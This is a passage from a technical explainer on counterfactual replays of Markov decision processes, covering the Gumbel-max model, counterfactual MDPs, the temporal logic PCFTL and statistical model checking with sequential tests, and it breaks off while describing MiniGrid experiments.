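A second method discards no draws. The highest score in the observed step has a standard Gumbel distribution, whichever state it belongs to. The method therefore draws the highest score first, assigns it to the observed next state, and draws the remaining scores from Gumbel distributions truncated at that value. Subtracting each state's log-probability from its score recovers the noise.

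For the robot that slipped onto the hazard, we can do without sampling. South leads to s3 with probability 0.8 and to s1 and s4 with probability 0.1 each, so the slip to s1 means that W(s3) > 8 · W(s1) and W(s4) > W(s1). East leads to s1 with probability 0.6 and leaves the robot in s0 with probability 0.4, so it also leads to s1 if W(s0) > ⅔ · W(s1). The probability that all three conditions hold is

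∫ e^(−x) · e^(−8x) · e^(−x) · e^(−2x/3) dx = 1 / (1 + 8 + 1 + ⅔) = 0.09375

Dividing by 0.1, the probability of the slip, gives 0.9375. According to the Gumbel-max model, going east would very probably have put this robot on the hazard too, although only 60% of robots that go east end up there.

Whether the model's answer is reasonable depends on why the robot slipped. Since s1 lies east of s0, a gust of wind from the west would explain the slip and would also have helped a robot trying to go east, so the answer would be reasonable. But if a wheel lost its grip, the same fault might have left the robot stuck in s0. The Gumbel-max model uses a separate random term for each destination, so a slip to s1 always counts as evidence that s1 was easy to reach at that moment.

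### A light switch

A light switch with two states, On and Off, is simple enough to replay completely. The action Switch changes the state with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no effect. The action Nop ("no operation") leaves the state as it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes it. The policy chooses Switch when the state is Off and Nop when it is On. One run starts in Off and moves to On, as expected. The policy then chooses Nop, but the state goes back to Off, which had a probability of only 0.1.

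What would have happened if the policy had chosen Switch in that last step? Let D be the noise for Off minus the noise for On. Nop led to Off, so Off had the higher score:

log 0.1 + G(Off) > log 0.9 + G(On), which means D > log 9 ≈ 2.2

Switch swaps the two probabilities, so it leads to Off if

log 0.9 + G(Off) > log 0.1 + G(On), which means D > −log 9 ≈ −2.2

Any D above 2.2 is also above −2.2, so the light would have gone off with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for a fresh attempt. Stability gives the same result without calculation, because Switch makes Off more likely and On less likely than Nop does.

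An unsurprising observation changes the probabilities much less. Suppose Nop had left the light on, as it does nine times out of ten. Then D is below 2.2, and Switch leads to Off if D is also above −2.2. D lies between the two values with probability 0.8, so the probability of Off in the replay is 0.8/0.9, or 8/9, which is close to the 0.9 it would be without the observation.

The two replays average out to the ordinary prediction, since 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 8/9 = 0.9. Oberst and Sontag prove in general that if one replays every run the old policy could have produced, and weights each by its probability, the average reward equals the new policy's expected reward in fresh runs. Replays therefore divide a policy's overall effect among individual runs without changing the total.

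### The counterfactual MDP

One replayed step is a small calculation. To find out what a new policy would have done over a whole run, or which policy would have done best, one needs the replay probabilities for every state and action the new policy might visit. The counterfactual MDP collects them in a single model:

- Its states are pairs (s, t) of an original state and a time step, because the run reveals different noise at each step.
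- It starts in the first state of the observed path.
- At each step t of the observed path, the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is the probability that s′ has the highest score, given the noise inferred from the run's own transition at t.
- After the end of the observed path, it uses the ordinary transition probabilities, since there is nothing left to condition on.

In the third rule, only the use of scores is specific to the Gumbel-max model. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) defines the counterfactual MDP for any SCM that fits the original MDP.

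For the light switch, the table gives the probability that the next state is Off.

| State and action | Ordinary MDP | Replay, step 1 | Replay, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, Switch | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off, Nop | 0.9 | 8/9 | 1 |
| On, Switch | 0.9 | unreachable | 1 |
| On, Nop | 0.1 | unreachable | 1 |

The original policy chooses Switch and then Nop, and the table returns Off, On, Off with probability 1. Every counterfactual MDP reproduces the observed run when the actions are unchanged, because the inferred noise includes only values that lead from each observed state and action to the observed next state.

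All the entries for the second step are 1. On this run, no policy could have left the light on after two steps, although the best policy does so with probability 0.9 in a fresh run. Nop is unlikely to fail, and it fails only when the noise favours Off so strongly that the light ends up off whatever the state and action.

The result is an ordinary MDP whose states include the time, so standard model checking applies to it. It can be treated as an MDP because a replay passes through each time step, and so uses that step's noise, only once. The number of states grows with the length of the observed path. In practice, the transition probabilities are estimates. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) computes them by averaging over samples of the inferred noise, which gives the correct value on average but leaves some sampling error.

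A policy may survive the observed period but end it in a dangerous position, so the ordinary transitions after the end of the path matter. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) uses them in PCFTL, whose formulas can extend beyond the last observed state.

### Reviewing a treatment policy case by case

Oberst and Sontag developed their method for checking learned policies against past records. They tested it on a simulator of sepsis patients with four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. A patient dies if three are out of range, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The reward is 1 for going home, −1 for death and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

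A nearly optimal policy, which took a random action 5% of the time, produced records of 1,000 patients. Oberst and Sontag then hid the glucose level and whether the patient had diabetes, estimated an MDP from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on that MDP. They expected this policy to be poor and wanted to know whether replays would reveal this.

The predicted average reward did not reveal the problem. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the original policy earned 0.31 on average. The estimated MDP predicted 0.81 for the new policy, but that policy earned −0.27 in the simulator. Replaying the recorded patients under the new policy gave a similarly optimistic estimate. The averaging result leads us to expect this, because the replays used the same estimated MDP and could not correct its errors. Hidden variables were only part of the problem, since a model that could use every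 variable still predicted 0.58 for a policy that earned −0.19.

The individual replays were more useful. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but went home in most replays. Oberst and Sontag propose that doctors read these patients' charts, since these are the cases where the model's predictions differ most from what happened. One such patient went home in all five replays, but the chart showed dangerously low glucose at several points where the new policy would have stopped treatment. The model could not represent glucose, and in its data most patients whose other three vital signs were normal went home once treatment stopped.

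A reviewer can use a replay like this to identify which assumption to check, which narrows the search considerably when a learned policy has thousands of recorded runs. The replay doesn't establish that the patient would have lived.

### When the observed run no longer matters

A replay can drift away from the run it started from. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that the observation may then stop affecting the result, although the calculation still looks like a counterfactual.

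Suppose that, at some step, the observed patient could have become stable or critical, and became critical against odds of a thousand to one. In the replay, a different treatment has already moved the patient to a recovery ward, where the next state is discharge with probability 0.7 or relapse with probability 0.3. The observed step gives some information about the noise for "stable" and "critical", but none about the noise for "discharge" and "relapse", because those states were impossible at that point in the real run. The replay therefore uses the same probabilities as for any new patient, 0.7 and 0.3.

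Suppose the observed run takes action a in state s at time t, and the replay takes action a′ in state s′ at the same time. The observed run exerts a *1-step influence* on (s′, a′) if (s, a) and (s′, a′) share at least one possible successor state. If they share none, the replay probabilities equal those of the original MDP. Kazemi and colleagues test for shared successors because the replay probabilities are sampled estimates, so comparing them directly with the original ones could never establish exact equality.

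However, the observation may change nothing even when the two actions share a successor. Suppose the observed treatment could lead to recovery, a stable condition or a worse one, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the patient recovered. If the alternative leads to "stable" with probability 0.6 and "worse" with probability 0.4, the treatments share two successors. Both treatments give these two outcomes in the ratio 3 to 2, so the Gumbel-max model still returns 0.6 and 0.4 for the alternative. The definition therefore identifies steps where the observation can change the probabilities, including some where it does not.

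The loss of influence also comes more from the causal model than from the world. A gust that pushed the robot in the plane half a metre would push it half a metre anywhere else, so the recorded disturbances remain relevant however far the replay strays. In a Gumbel-max model that divides the plane into squares, the same gust has no effect on a replay in a distant part of the grid. Lally and colleagues show that counterfactual stability does not constrain steps without shared successors, so a different model that fits the same MDP could still connect them.

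### Keeping the replay close to the run

Requiring influence at every step may leave the replay almost no freedom to depart from the observed path, which is a problem if that path ended in disaster. Kazemi and colleagues therefore relax the condition. For an observed path of length T, the path exerts a *k-step influence* on a state and action at time t if some continuation of k steps from there includes at least one step with 1-step influence. If fewer than k steps of the path remain, so that t + k ≥ T, the condition counts as satisfied. A larger k weakens the requirement, and once k exceeds T there is no constraint.

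Their algorithm removes everything else from the counterfactual MDP:

1. For each observed state and action, collect all the possible next states.
2. Search backwards from these states through the original MDP, and keep every state that can reach one of them within k steps.
3. Keep the transitions between these states, with their replay probabilities, and all transitions in the last steps of the path, where the condition counts as satisfied.
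4. Delete states that the replay cannot reach, states with no way out, and actions with any chance of leading outside the model.
5. Compute the policy with the highest expected reward in what remains, changing at most m of the observed actions.

Constructing the restricted model takes polynomial time, and the result can be much smaller than the full counterfactual MDP. The table gives the number of states for three test models.

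| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 7 | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 12 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 192 |
| Epidemic | 8 | 43 | 157 | 210 | 19,355 |
| Sepsis | 11 | 14 | 3,477 | 4,055 | 6,996 |

In the grid world, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding a dangerous square in the middle. The observed run has length 11 and enters the dangerous square at step 3. For k up to 6, the best replay was no better than the observed run, because every path that met the condition led back to danger. From k = 7, the replay could reach the goal and attained the highest possible value.

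The sepsis results depended on how badly the observed run had gone. If the patient was neither dead nor discharged after ten steps, k = 3 was enough for the best attainable result, but if the outcome was catastrophic, only large values of k brought an improvement. The first few treatments largely determine whether such a patient lives, and changing them leads far from the recorded path.

In the epidemic model, one of ten people is infected at the start, and the observed policy does nothing for seven steps. At each step, a policy can vaccinate one infected or one susceptible person, who then leaves the model. The expected reward rose steadily with k for values above 2, and with the number of actions the replay could change. The replay could end the epidemic in the first step, by vaccinating the infected person, only without the constraint.

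Kazemi and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between reward and influence, in which replays can often be optimal or nearly optimal and still reflect the observed run. Two of the three models give reason to doubt that k measures influence well.

Once the observed run in the grid world enters the dangerous square, it stays there with probability 1. Because staying was certain, observing it gives no information about the noise. From step 3 onwards, every replay is therefore an ordinary prediction, whichever squares it visits. During those steps, the constraint at k = 7 only limits the reward, although Kazemi and colleagues consider these replays better informed than unconstrained ones. Any run that ends in a permanent failure can likewise inform a replay only up to the moment of failure.

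The epidemic model has a different problem, caused by its states, which record the numbers of susceptible people, infected people and vaccines left. The observed run always has 20 vaccines. Once a replay has used one, it has at most 19, so it can never again share a successor with the observed run. Because a single vaccination ends the influence, the algorithm permits one only in the last steps, where the condition counts as satisfied. In this model, k determines how early the replay may start vaccinating.

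The vaccine count can also reverse the answer to a what-if question. In the first step, doing nothing leads to one new infection with probability 0.9 and to none with probability 0.1. Suppose a run has none, and we ask whether there would have been one if the policy had vaccinated a susceptible person instead. The ordinary probability of a new infection after vaccinating is 8/9. Because the vaccine counts differ, observing no infection doesn't change this probability in the Gumbel-max model. But an engineer could just as well attach the noise to the number of new infections and compute the rest of the state from it, which leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Vaccinating makes "no new infection" slightly more likely than doing nothing does (1/9 against 1/10), so by stability the replay in this version would have no new infection, with probability 1.

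## PCFTL, a temporal logic with what-if operators

A counterfactual MDP describes how a recorded run could have gone under other actions. To query it, an engineer must specify which policy takes over, at which step of the run, and what requirement the new run should meet. PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic) combines all three in one formula. Kazemi and Paoletti introduced the logic in 2022 and published a journal version with Jessica Lally in 2025.

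### The what-if operator

PCFTL replaces the probability operator of PCTL* with

I@t.P≥p(φ)

This means that if we had applied the intervention I t steps ago, φ would have had a probability of at least p. An intervention could change any equation of the SCM, but Kazemi and Paoletti consider only interventions that replace the current policy π with another policy π′. Both policies are memoryless and deterministic. The empty intervention ∅ keeps π.

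The formula is true or false of an MDP, a policy π and an observed path that π has produced. One evaluates it as follows:

1. Take the last t steps of the observed path, which contain t + 1 states.
2. Build the counterfactual MDP for this part of the path, using the Gumbel-max model.
3. Let π′ choose every action from the first of these states onwards, which gives a Markov chain.
4. Compute the probability of φ in this chain, and compare it with p.

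Writing "=?" in place of "≥p" asks for the probability itself. The other comparisons (<, ≤ and >) are also allowed.

The formula φ can be any path formula of PCTL*, with a time interval on each temporal operator. In φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, the interval means that φ₂ must hold at some step from a to b. The 2022 version required b to be finite, but the journal version also allows infinity. Steps are counted from the intervention, not from the end of the observed path. If π′ takes over at a point ten steps before the present, G[0,5] covers the first five of those steps, and F[10,10] refers to the present state.

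### Prediction and hindsight

The light switch example shows what the offset t does. As before, π chooses Switch in Off and Nop in On, and the observed run is Off, On, Off. The intervention I replaces π with a policy that always chooses Nop. The run starts and ends in Off, so every probability in the table is for the same starting state.

| Path formula | ∅@0 | I@0 | ∅@2 | I@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
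| X On (on after one step) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1/9 |
| F[2,2] On (on after two steps) | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| F[3,3] On (on after three steps) | 0.9 | 0.244 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If t is 0, the relevant part of the path is just the current state. It contains no transition to infer noise from, so the counterfactual MDP is the original MDP started in that state. If there is also no intervention, the operator is the ordinary probability operator of PCTL*, applied to the Markov chain that π induces. Every PCTL* formula can therefore be written in PCFTL. With an intervention, the operator expresses a prediction about what will happen if π′ replaces π now.

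If t > 0, the operator expresses a counterfactual. The empty intervention then replays the observed run, so the first two entries under ∅@2 are 1 and 0. Under I@2, the light is certain to be off after two steps, because the noise in the second step turned it off whatever the policy did.

A result for t = 0 depends only on the MDP and the policies, but a result for t above 0 also depends on the Gumbel-max model. For the robot that tried to go south and slipped onto the hazard, let I be a policy that goes east. Then I@1.P=?(X hazard) is 0.9375 in the Gumbel-max model, but the two other equations for "east" give 1 and 0. Lally and colleagues, three of whom wrote the journal version, warn that assuming one fixed SCM can lead to invalid counterfactual conclusions.

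### After the observed path ends

The last row of the table covers an unobserved step. Both replays are in Off after two steps, but π then chooses Switch, which turns the light on with probability 0.9, while the other policy chooses Nop. From here on, the counterfactual MDP uses the ordinary transition probabilities.

Kazemi and Paoletti illustrate why this matters with the requirement G[0,H] ¬obstacle, under which a robot must not hit an obstacle for H steps. Suppose neither the observed run nor its replay under π′ hits one. Earlier counterfactual methods for MDPs, including that of Oberst and Sontag, considered only the observed period, so they would rate the two policies as equally safe even though the runs may have ended in different places.

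Suppose H is 30 and the recording has ten steps. The observed run ends in a narrow corridor, where π hits an obstacle within the next 20 steps with probability 0.3. The replay ends in an open hall, where π′ does so with probability 0.02. The requirement then has probability 0.7 under ∅@10 and 0.98 under I@10. The difference comes entirely from the 20 steps after the recording. With a short recording and a long deadline, a PCFTL formula may therefore be mostly a prediction, even if t is above 0.

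### Why a formula needs a path

In a Markov chain, the current state determines the probabilities of everything that follows. A PCTL* formula is therefore true or false of a state, and a model checker can ignore how the system got there. Evaluating a PCFTL formula also requires the path to the current state, because earlier transitions carry information about the noise.

For example, suppose another run of the light switch stays in Off for two steps because Switch fails twice. Like the first run, it starts and ends in Off. In the first run, always choosing Nop would have turned the light on after one step with probability 1/9. In the second run, this probability is 0. Switch left the light off, an outcome with probability 1/10, and Nop makes Off more likely, so by counterfactual stability the light would have stayed off. No PCTL* formula can distinguish the two runs by their final state,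 but I@2.P>0(X On) is true of the first and false of the second. PCFTL is therefore strictly more expressive than PCTL*.

Only the what-if operators refer to earlier states in a path. A plain label such as "goal" holds for a path if it holds in the path's last state.

### Rewards and treatment effects

The reward formula I@t.R≤k≥r holds if the expected total reward over the first k states, counted from the intervention, would have been at least r. If each state where the light is on gives a reward of 1, ∅@2.R≤3=? is 1, because the observed run visits On once. Always choosing Nop would have earned 1/9 in expectation.

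Two further operators measure the effect of choosing one intervention over another:

Δ[I₁, I₀]@t.P>d(φ)

is true if the probability of φ under I₁@t exceeds its probability under I₀@t by more than d, a number between −1 and 1. The other operator compares expected rewards in the same way.

These operators correspond to two quantities from statistics. The individual treatment effect (ITE) is the difference between an individual's outcome with a treatment and their outcome without it. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average of this difference over everyone who shares certain observed characteristics. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE)* (Vegetabile, 2021) shows that the two can have opposite signs. In one example, an individual's effect is 1 + x + z, where x is observed and z is not. The two variables are correlated so that the average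 effect is 1 for every value of x, but the effect is negative for about 36% of individuals.

In PCFTL, Δ with t = 0 is a CATE conditioned on the current state. For the formula F[2,2] On, always choosing Nop instead of following π has an effect of 0.18 − 0.9 = −0.72. With t = 2, the effect is 0. Always choosing Nop is much worse in general, but on this run it would have made no difference to whether the light was on at the end.

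Kazemi and Paoletti describe Δ with t above 0 as a form of ITE, where the individual is a single run. Strictly, an ITE belongs to one exact value of the noise, which nobody observes, so they average over all the noise values compatible with the run. In the clinic example, one patient did not recover under treatment 1. Treatment 0 would have cured a fifth of the patients with that record, so the estimated effect of choosing it instead is 0.2, although the true effect for any one patient is either 0 or 1. Similarly, an effect of 0.2 on a failed run of a learned policy means that the other policy would have prevented the failure under some of the possible noise values and not under others, rather than that it would have improved the run slightly.

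PCFTL has no formula for the average treatment effect over a whole population, because every formula needs an observed path and therefore a current state. One can compute this effect by averaging the CATE over the initial states, weighted by the initial distribution.

### Reading some formulas

Kazemi and Paoletti list properties that an engineer might want to check. Here |τ| is the number of states in the observed path, so an offset of |τ| − 1 puts the intervention at the start of the path.

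**I@|τ|−1.P≥0.99(G[0,20] signal < threshold)** means that if π′ had been in control from the beginning, the signal would have stayed below the threshold for the first 20 steps with probability at least 0.99.

The formula **∅@t.P<p(ψ) → I@t.P≥p(ψ)**, where ψ is short for G[a,b] φ, means that if π keeps φ true throughout the interval with probability below p, then π′ would have kept it true with probability at least p. The 2022 version calls this a regret monitor. If the interval lies within the recording, the left side means that the observed run broke the requirement. The formula is also true whenever the run met the requirement, because an implication with a false left side is true. Replacing the arrow with "and" would flag only the runs that π′ would have saved.

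Kazemi and Paoletti interpret I@10.R≤|τ|≥200 to mean that the expected reward would have been over 200 if π′ had been in control for the last ten steps. But the operator counts rewards from the intervention onward, so the upper limit |τ| extends past the end of the observed path. If the path has 50 states, the formula adds up 50 rewards, of which the first 11 belong to the observed period and the other 39 are predictions.

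The formula `I@t.P=?(F[u,u] (¬φ ∧ Δ[I″, ∅]@0.P>0(F[1,H] φ)))` asks for the probability that, if π′ had taken over t steps ago, φ would have been false u steps later and switching at that point to a third policy, π″, would have made a recovery within H steps more likely. The inner ∅ stands for π′, not π, because π′ is in control at that point.

### Reduction to PCTL* model checking

A PCTL* model checker evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. To check P≥0.9 [ F P≥0.99 [ G ¬hazard ] ], it first finds every state where the inner formula is true and gives these states a new label, such as "secure". The outer formula becomes P≥0.9 [ F secure ]. Its path formula, F secure, is now in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has temporal operators but no P.

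Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata*, describe the standard way to compute the probability of an LTL formula in a Markov chain:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads the labels along a run and keeps track of what the formula still requires.
2. Combine the chain and the automaton into a product, whose states record the position in both.
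3. Find the groups of product states that a run can never leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. Every run ends up in such a group, and the automaton determines whether the formula is true there.
4. Compute the probability of reaching a group where it is true.

The last three steps take polynomial time in the size of the chain and the automaton, but the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

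PCFTL needs one change to this procedure, because an inner what-if formula is true of a path and the model checker cannot label a single state with it. Kazemi and Paoletti therefore add memory to the model. Let T be the number of states needed to evaluate the inner formula, which is its largest offset plus one. Each state in the new model is a sequence containing the original model's current state and up to T − 1 states before it. A transition adds the next state and drops the oldest if the sequence would otherwise exceed T states. The sequence doesn't need to include the actions, because the policy determines them. The model checker can then label each sequence, and the rest of the procedure is the same as for PCTL*.

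This shows that PCFTL is decidable. Kazemi and Paoletti also conclude that model checking remains polynomial in the size of the Markov chain, but this is true only if T is fixed. If the MDP has |S| states, there can be |S|ᵀ sequences of length T, so the memory can multiply the number of states by |S|ᵀ⁻¹. With 100 states, looking back three steps can require 100 million sequences, and looking back ten steps 10²². Many of these sequences may be impossible under the policy. If each state has at most two successors, at most 102,400 sequences remain for ten steps, but this limit doubles with every further step. The model checker also has to build and check a separate counterfactual MDP for each sequence.

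Formulas that don't nest what-if operators avoid this growth. Each concerns a single observed path and therefore a single counterfactual MDP, which has one copy of the state space for each of the t + 1 time steps. With 100 states and t = 10, that is only 1,100 states.

Nested formulas also reveal a gap in the reduction. By the definition of PCFTL, an inner formula inherits the counterfactual MDP of the outer one, but the procedure computes its labels from the original MDP. Consider this formula for the light switch:

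∅@2.P=?(X ∅@0.P≥0.5(X On))

The outer operator replays the first step, which leads to On. The inner formula is true if the light will stay on with probability at least 0.5. This holds in the original MDP, where Nop keeps the light on with probability 0.9, so the procedure returns 1. The correct value is 0, because the light is certain to go off in the counterfactual MDP. Recomputing the labels in each counterfactual MDP would fix this. The logic would remain decidable, because there are finitely many such models to check, but checking would take even more computation.

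### Named policies only

A PCFTL formula compares only the policies it names, whereas standard model checking of an MDP covers all policies. Even if a formula shows that π′ would not have prevented a failure, another policy might have. PCFTL also cannot express that no policy could have left the light on at the end of the observed run. One can establish this by computing Pmax for that outcome directly on the counterfactual MDP, which gives 0.

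Naming the policies makes the problem easier because it turns each MDP into a Markov chain. According to *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013), checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete for Markov chains but 2EXPTIME-complete for MDPs. So once the policy is fixed, the standard method still builds a doubly exponential automaton, but the problem doesn't require one. The restriction to named policies also suits a common situation in reinforcement learning, where an engineer wants to compare a trained policy with a possible replacement.

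The logics PHL and HyperPCTL can quantify over policies but cannot reuse the noise from a recorded run. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic for Reasoning about Bounded Policies*, by Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, proposes a logic for reasoning explicitly about policies of limited size in MDPs. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (2025) adds interventions to a temporal logic without probabilities. In that logic, the noise values are part of the input, so each intervention produces a single sequence of events, and checking a formula takes polynomial time. In an MDP, the observed path rarely determines the noise exactly, so a PCFTL formula needs a probability even when it is about the past.

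## Checking PCFTL formulas by sampling

In the journal version, Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti did not implement the reduction to PCTL*, and they leave exact algorithms for future work. They use statistical model checking instead, as Kazemi and Paoletti had done in the 2022 preprint. To check I@t.P≥0.9(φ) on an observed path, the method works as follows:

1. Draw noise values that are compatible with the last t steps of the path, and fresh noise for any later steps.
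2. Run the new policy with this noise, which gives one replay.
3. Record a success if φ is true of the replay, and a failure otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are enough results for a verdict.

Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, explain that numerical methods scale poorly with the size of the model, whereas sampling requires only simulated runs. They add that sampling may give a wrong verdict, although one can bound the probability of an error. Besides a simulator, checking counterfactuals requires the transition probabilities for every step the method replays, because the Gumbel-max model computes its scores from them.

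Sampling can check only part of PCFTL. Every temporal operator needs a finite deadline, because a replay has to end before we can check the formula on it. What-if operators cannot be nested, because the number of replays grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. If an outer formula takes 100 replays and each requires 100 more to test an inner formula, the inner tests take 10,000 replays in total. Sampling therefore cannot check the formula from the previous section about switching to a third policy after a violation. Temporal operators can still be nested, so a formula can require a robot to find a key, then a door, then the goal.

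### When to stop sampling

Let p be the unknown probability that a replay satisfies φ. The formula is true if p is at least 0.9. When p is very close to 0.9, however, no reasonable number of replays can show which side it is on. The engineer therefore chooses a margin δ and tests two hypotheses with a gap between them. In the experiments of Kazemi and Paoletti, δ is 0.02, which gives

H₀: p ≥ 0.92
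H₁: p ≤ 0.88

The gap from 0.88 to 0.92 is called the indifference region, because the engineer accepts either verdict if p lies inside it.

The method uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. After each replay, it compares how well the two hypotheses explain the results so far. With d successes in m replays, the likelihood ratio is

(0.88^d · 0.12^(m−d)) / (0.92^d · 0.08^(m−d))

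Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.957, and each failure multiplies it by 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. A low ratio favours H₀ and a high one favours H₁.

Two error rates determine when the test stops. The rate α bounds the probability of rejecting a true formula, and β bounds the probability of accepting a false one. The test accepts the formula once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), rejects it once the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α, and otherwise draws another replay. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the limits are about 0.21 and 16.

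The ratio drops below 0.21 after 36 replays if all of them succeed, and exceeds 16 after seven if all of them fail, since 1.5⁷ is about 17.1. A failure cancels the effect of about nine successes, so each failure adds about ten replays to the number needed for acceptance, which is 46 with one failure, 56 with two, and 66 with three.

The test therefore needs many more replays when p is close to the threshold. On average, it needs about 250 replays if p is 0.9, compared with about 40 if p is 0.99 and about 16 if p is 0.5.

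With β at 20%, a policy that meets the requirement with probability 0.88 can pass about one test in five. The chance of rejecting a policy that meets it with probability 0.92 is limited to α, which is only 5%. For a safety requirement, wrongly declaring the formula true is usually the worse mistake, because it lets an unsafe policy through. Lowering β to 0.01 while leaving α at 0.05 would raise the minimum number of straight successes needed for acceptance from 36 to 103, which is still a small number of simulations.

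Negations and conjunctions require adjusting the error rates. To test "not Φ", one tests Φ with α and β exchanged and then negates the verdict, because wrongly declaring "not Φ" true means wrongly declaring Φ false. For a conjunction of N formulas, each part gets an error rate of α/N, because a mistake in any of them can make the whole conjunction seem false. β stays the same, because a false conjunction passes only if the test declares every false part true.

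### Estimating the probability

The sequential test decides whether p is above a threshold but does not estimate p itself. The model checker PRISM likewise restricts this test to formulas with a threshold, and offers three other sampling methods mainly for formulas that ask for a number. For I@t.P=?(φ), Kazemi and Paoletti use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a sample size in advance. To estimate a probability to within δ, with a chance of at most α of missing by more, one needs

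n = ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

replays, rounded up. An error of 0.02 at 95% confidence takes 4,612 replays, over a hundred times as many as the shortest acceptance in the sequential test.

This figure does not depend on p, but it grows with the square of the range of possible outcomes. The difference between two policies' results on one replay can be −1, 0 or 1, a range twice as wide, so the same precision takes 18,445 replays. The problem is worse for rewards, because the total could in principle range from the lowest possible reward at every step to the highest at every step, even if real runs vary much less.

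Kazemi and Paoletti therefore suggest fixing the number of replays instead and computing a confidence interval from the results. If p is 0.95, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.02 after about 460 replays, a tenth of the number Hoeffding's inequality requires. But the approximation requires at least ten expected successes and ten expected failures, which means 10,000 replays for a failure that occurs once in a thousand. With fewer replays, one can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is valid for any sample size but usually wider than necessary.

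### Two policies on the same noise

Kazemi and Paoletti estimate the effect of replacing one policy with another by running both policies on every draw of the noise. They record 1 if only the new policy succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both have the same result, then average these paired differences. Sampling replays of each policy separately and subtracting the two success rates would estimate the same effect.

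Pairing helps because the policies often succeed or fail together. Suppose the new policy succeeds with probability 0.90 and the old one with probability 0.89, and under the same noise the old one never succeeds when the new one fails. With separate samples, the variance of the difference is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.89 · 0.11, or about 0.188. With shared noise, the difference is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, so its variance is about 0.0099. Sampling separately would therefore take about 19 times as many draws for the same precision.

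Pairing reduces the variance only when the noise tends to affect the two policies' results in the same way. If a gust from the west pushes one policy's robot to safety and the other's into a wall, sharing the noise makes their results differ more often and raises the variance. Pairing has no effect when one of the policies produced the observed run and the formula covers only the recorded steps, because replaying that policy always gives the observed result.

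A sequential test also works on paired differences, but it needs a different likelihood ratio because each difference can take three values. The test uses the t statistic, which is the average difference divided by its estimated standard error, and compares how likely this value is under each hypothesis. The indifference region is now measured in standard deviations, so with δ = 0.02 it extends 0.02 standard deviations to each side of the threshold. The test for expected rewards works the same way.

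The t statistic is undefined if the two policies are identical, because every difference is then 0 and so is the standard error. To detect this case, Kazemi and Paoletti run another sequential test of whether the two results agree with probability 1.

### The reach-avoid grid

The first experiment uses a grid of four rows and four columns. The robot has to reach a goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe area:

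¬unsafe U[0,10] goal

With probability 0.1, the environment moves the robot to a square other than the one its action would lead to. Kazemi and Paoletti wrote the original policy by hand and deliberately made it unsafe. The replacement is an optimal policy, computed by value iteration.

They recorded 100 runs of the original policy, replayed each under the optimal policy with 20 samples of the noise, and averaged the results. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the averages varied. Success rates were clearly higher in the replays than in the recorded runs. When the optimal policy took over one step later, the rates fell, because the original policy had already made one move. In a third version, the recordings contained only two states, so most of each replay was a prediction.

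These results were inevitable because Oberst and Sontag proved that replays, averaged over all the runs a policy could produce, give the new policy's ordinary success probability. The averages therefore show that an optimal policy is better than a bad one, which value iteration had already established. A PCFTL formula concerns a single run, and the experiment has only 20 replays for each run. If a run's true counterfactual probability is 0.5, an estimate from 20 replays has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.22.

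In the preprint, Kazemi and Paoletti used the averaging property to check their sampler. They compared the success rates from averaged replays with those from fresh runs of the new policy and found the two distributions indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the program infers and reuses the noise correctly.

However, the check cannot support choosing the Gumbel-max model, because every SCM that reproduces the MDP's probabilities would pass it. For example, both equations for "east" would pass, although they give different answers about the robot that slipped onto the hazard. Drawing more samples reduces sampling error, but not the error from choosing the wrong causal model.

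### Neural networks in MiniGrid

The second experiment uses neural-network policies on MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. Kazemi and Paoletti chose four tasks on 6 × 6 grids, with a deadline of 50 steps:

- **Empty:** reach the goal.
- **DoorKey:** find a key, then unlock a door, then reach the goal.
- **GoToDoor:** reach the door of a given colour.
- **Fetch:** pick up an object and carry it to the goal.

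The DoorKey requirement needs three nested temporal operators:

F[1,a] ( key ∧ F[1,b] ( door ∧ F[1,c] goal ) )

where a, b and c add up to 50. Nesting makes each replay slower to check. The worst-case time grows as (2L)^d, where L is the length of the replay and d is the depth of nesting, so with 50 steps and three levels it is proportional to a million.

Each task used two networks trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One trained for 10 million steps and the other for only 200 steps, or four runs of 50 steps each. The well-trained network produced the observed runs. The weak network then took over in the replays, either at the start or ten steps later.

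They checked three formulas. The first states that the trained network succeeds with probability at least 0.9, and the second that the weak network would have done so in the replay. The third states that switching to the weak network would have raised the probability of success. The table gives each verdict and the number of samples behind it. Where there are two numbers, the first is for a switch at the start and the second for a switch after ten steps.

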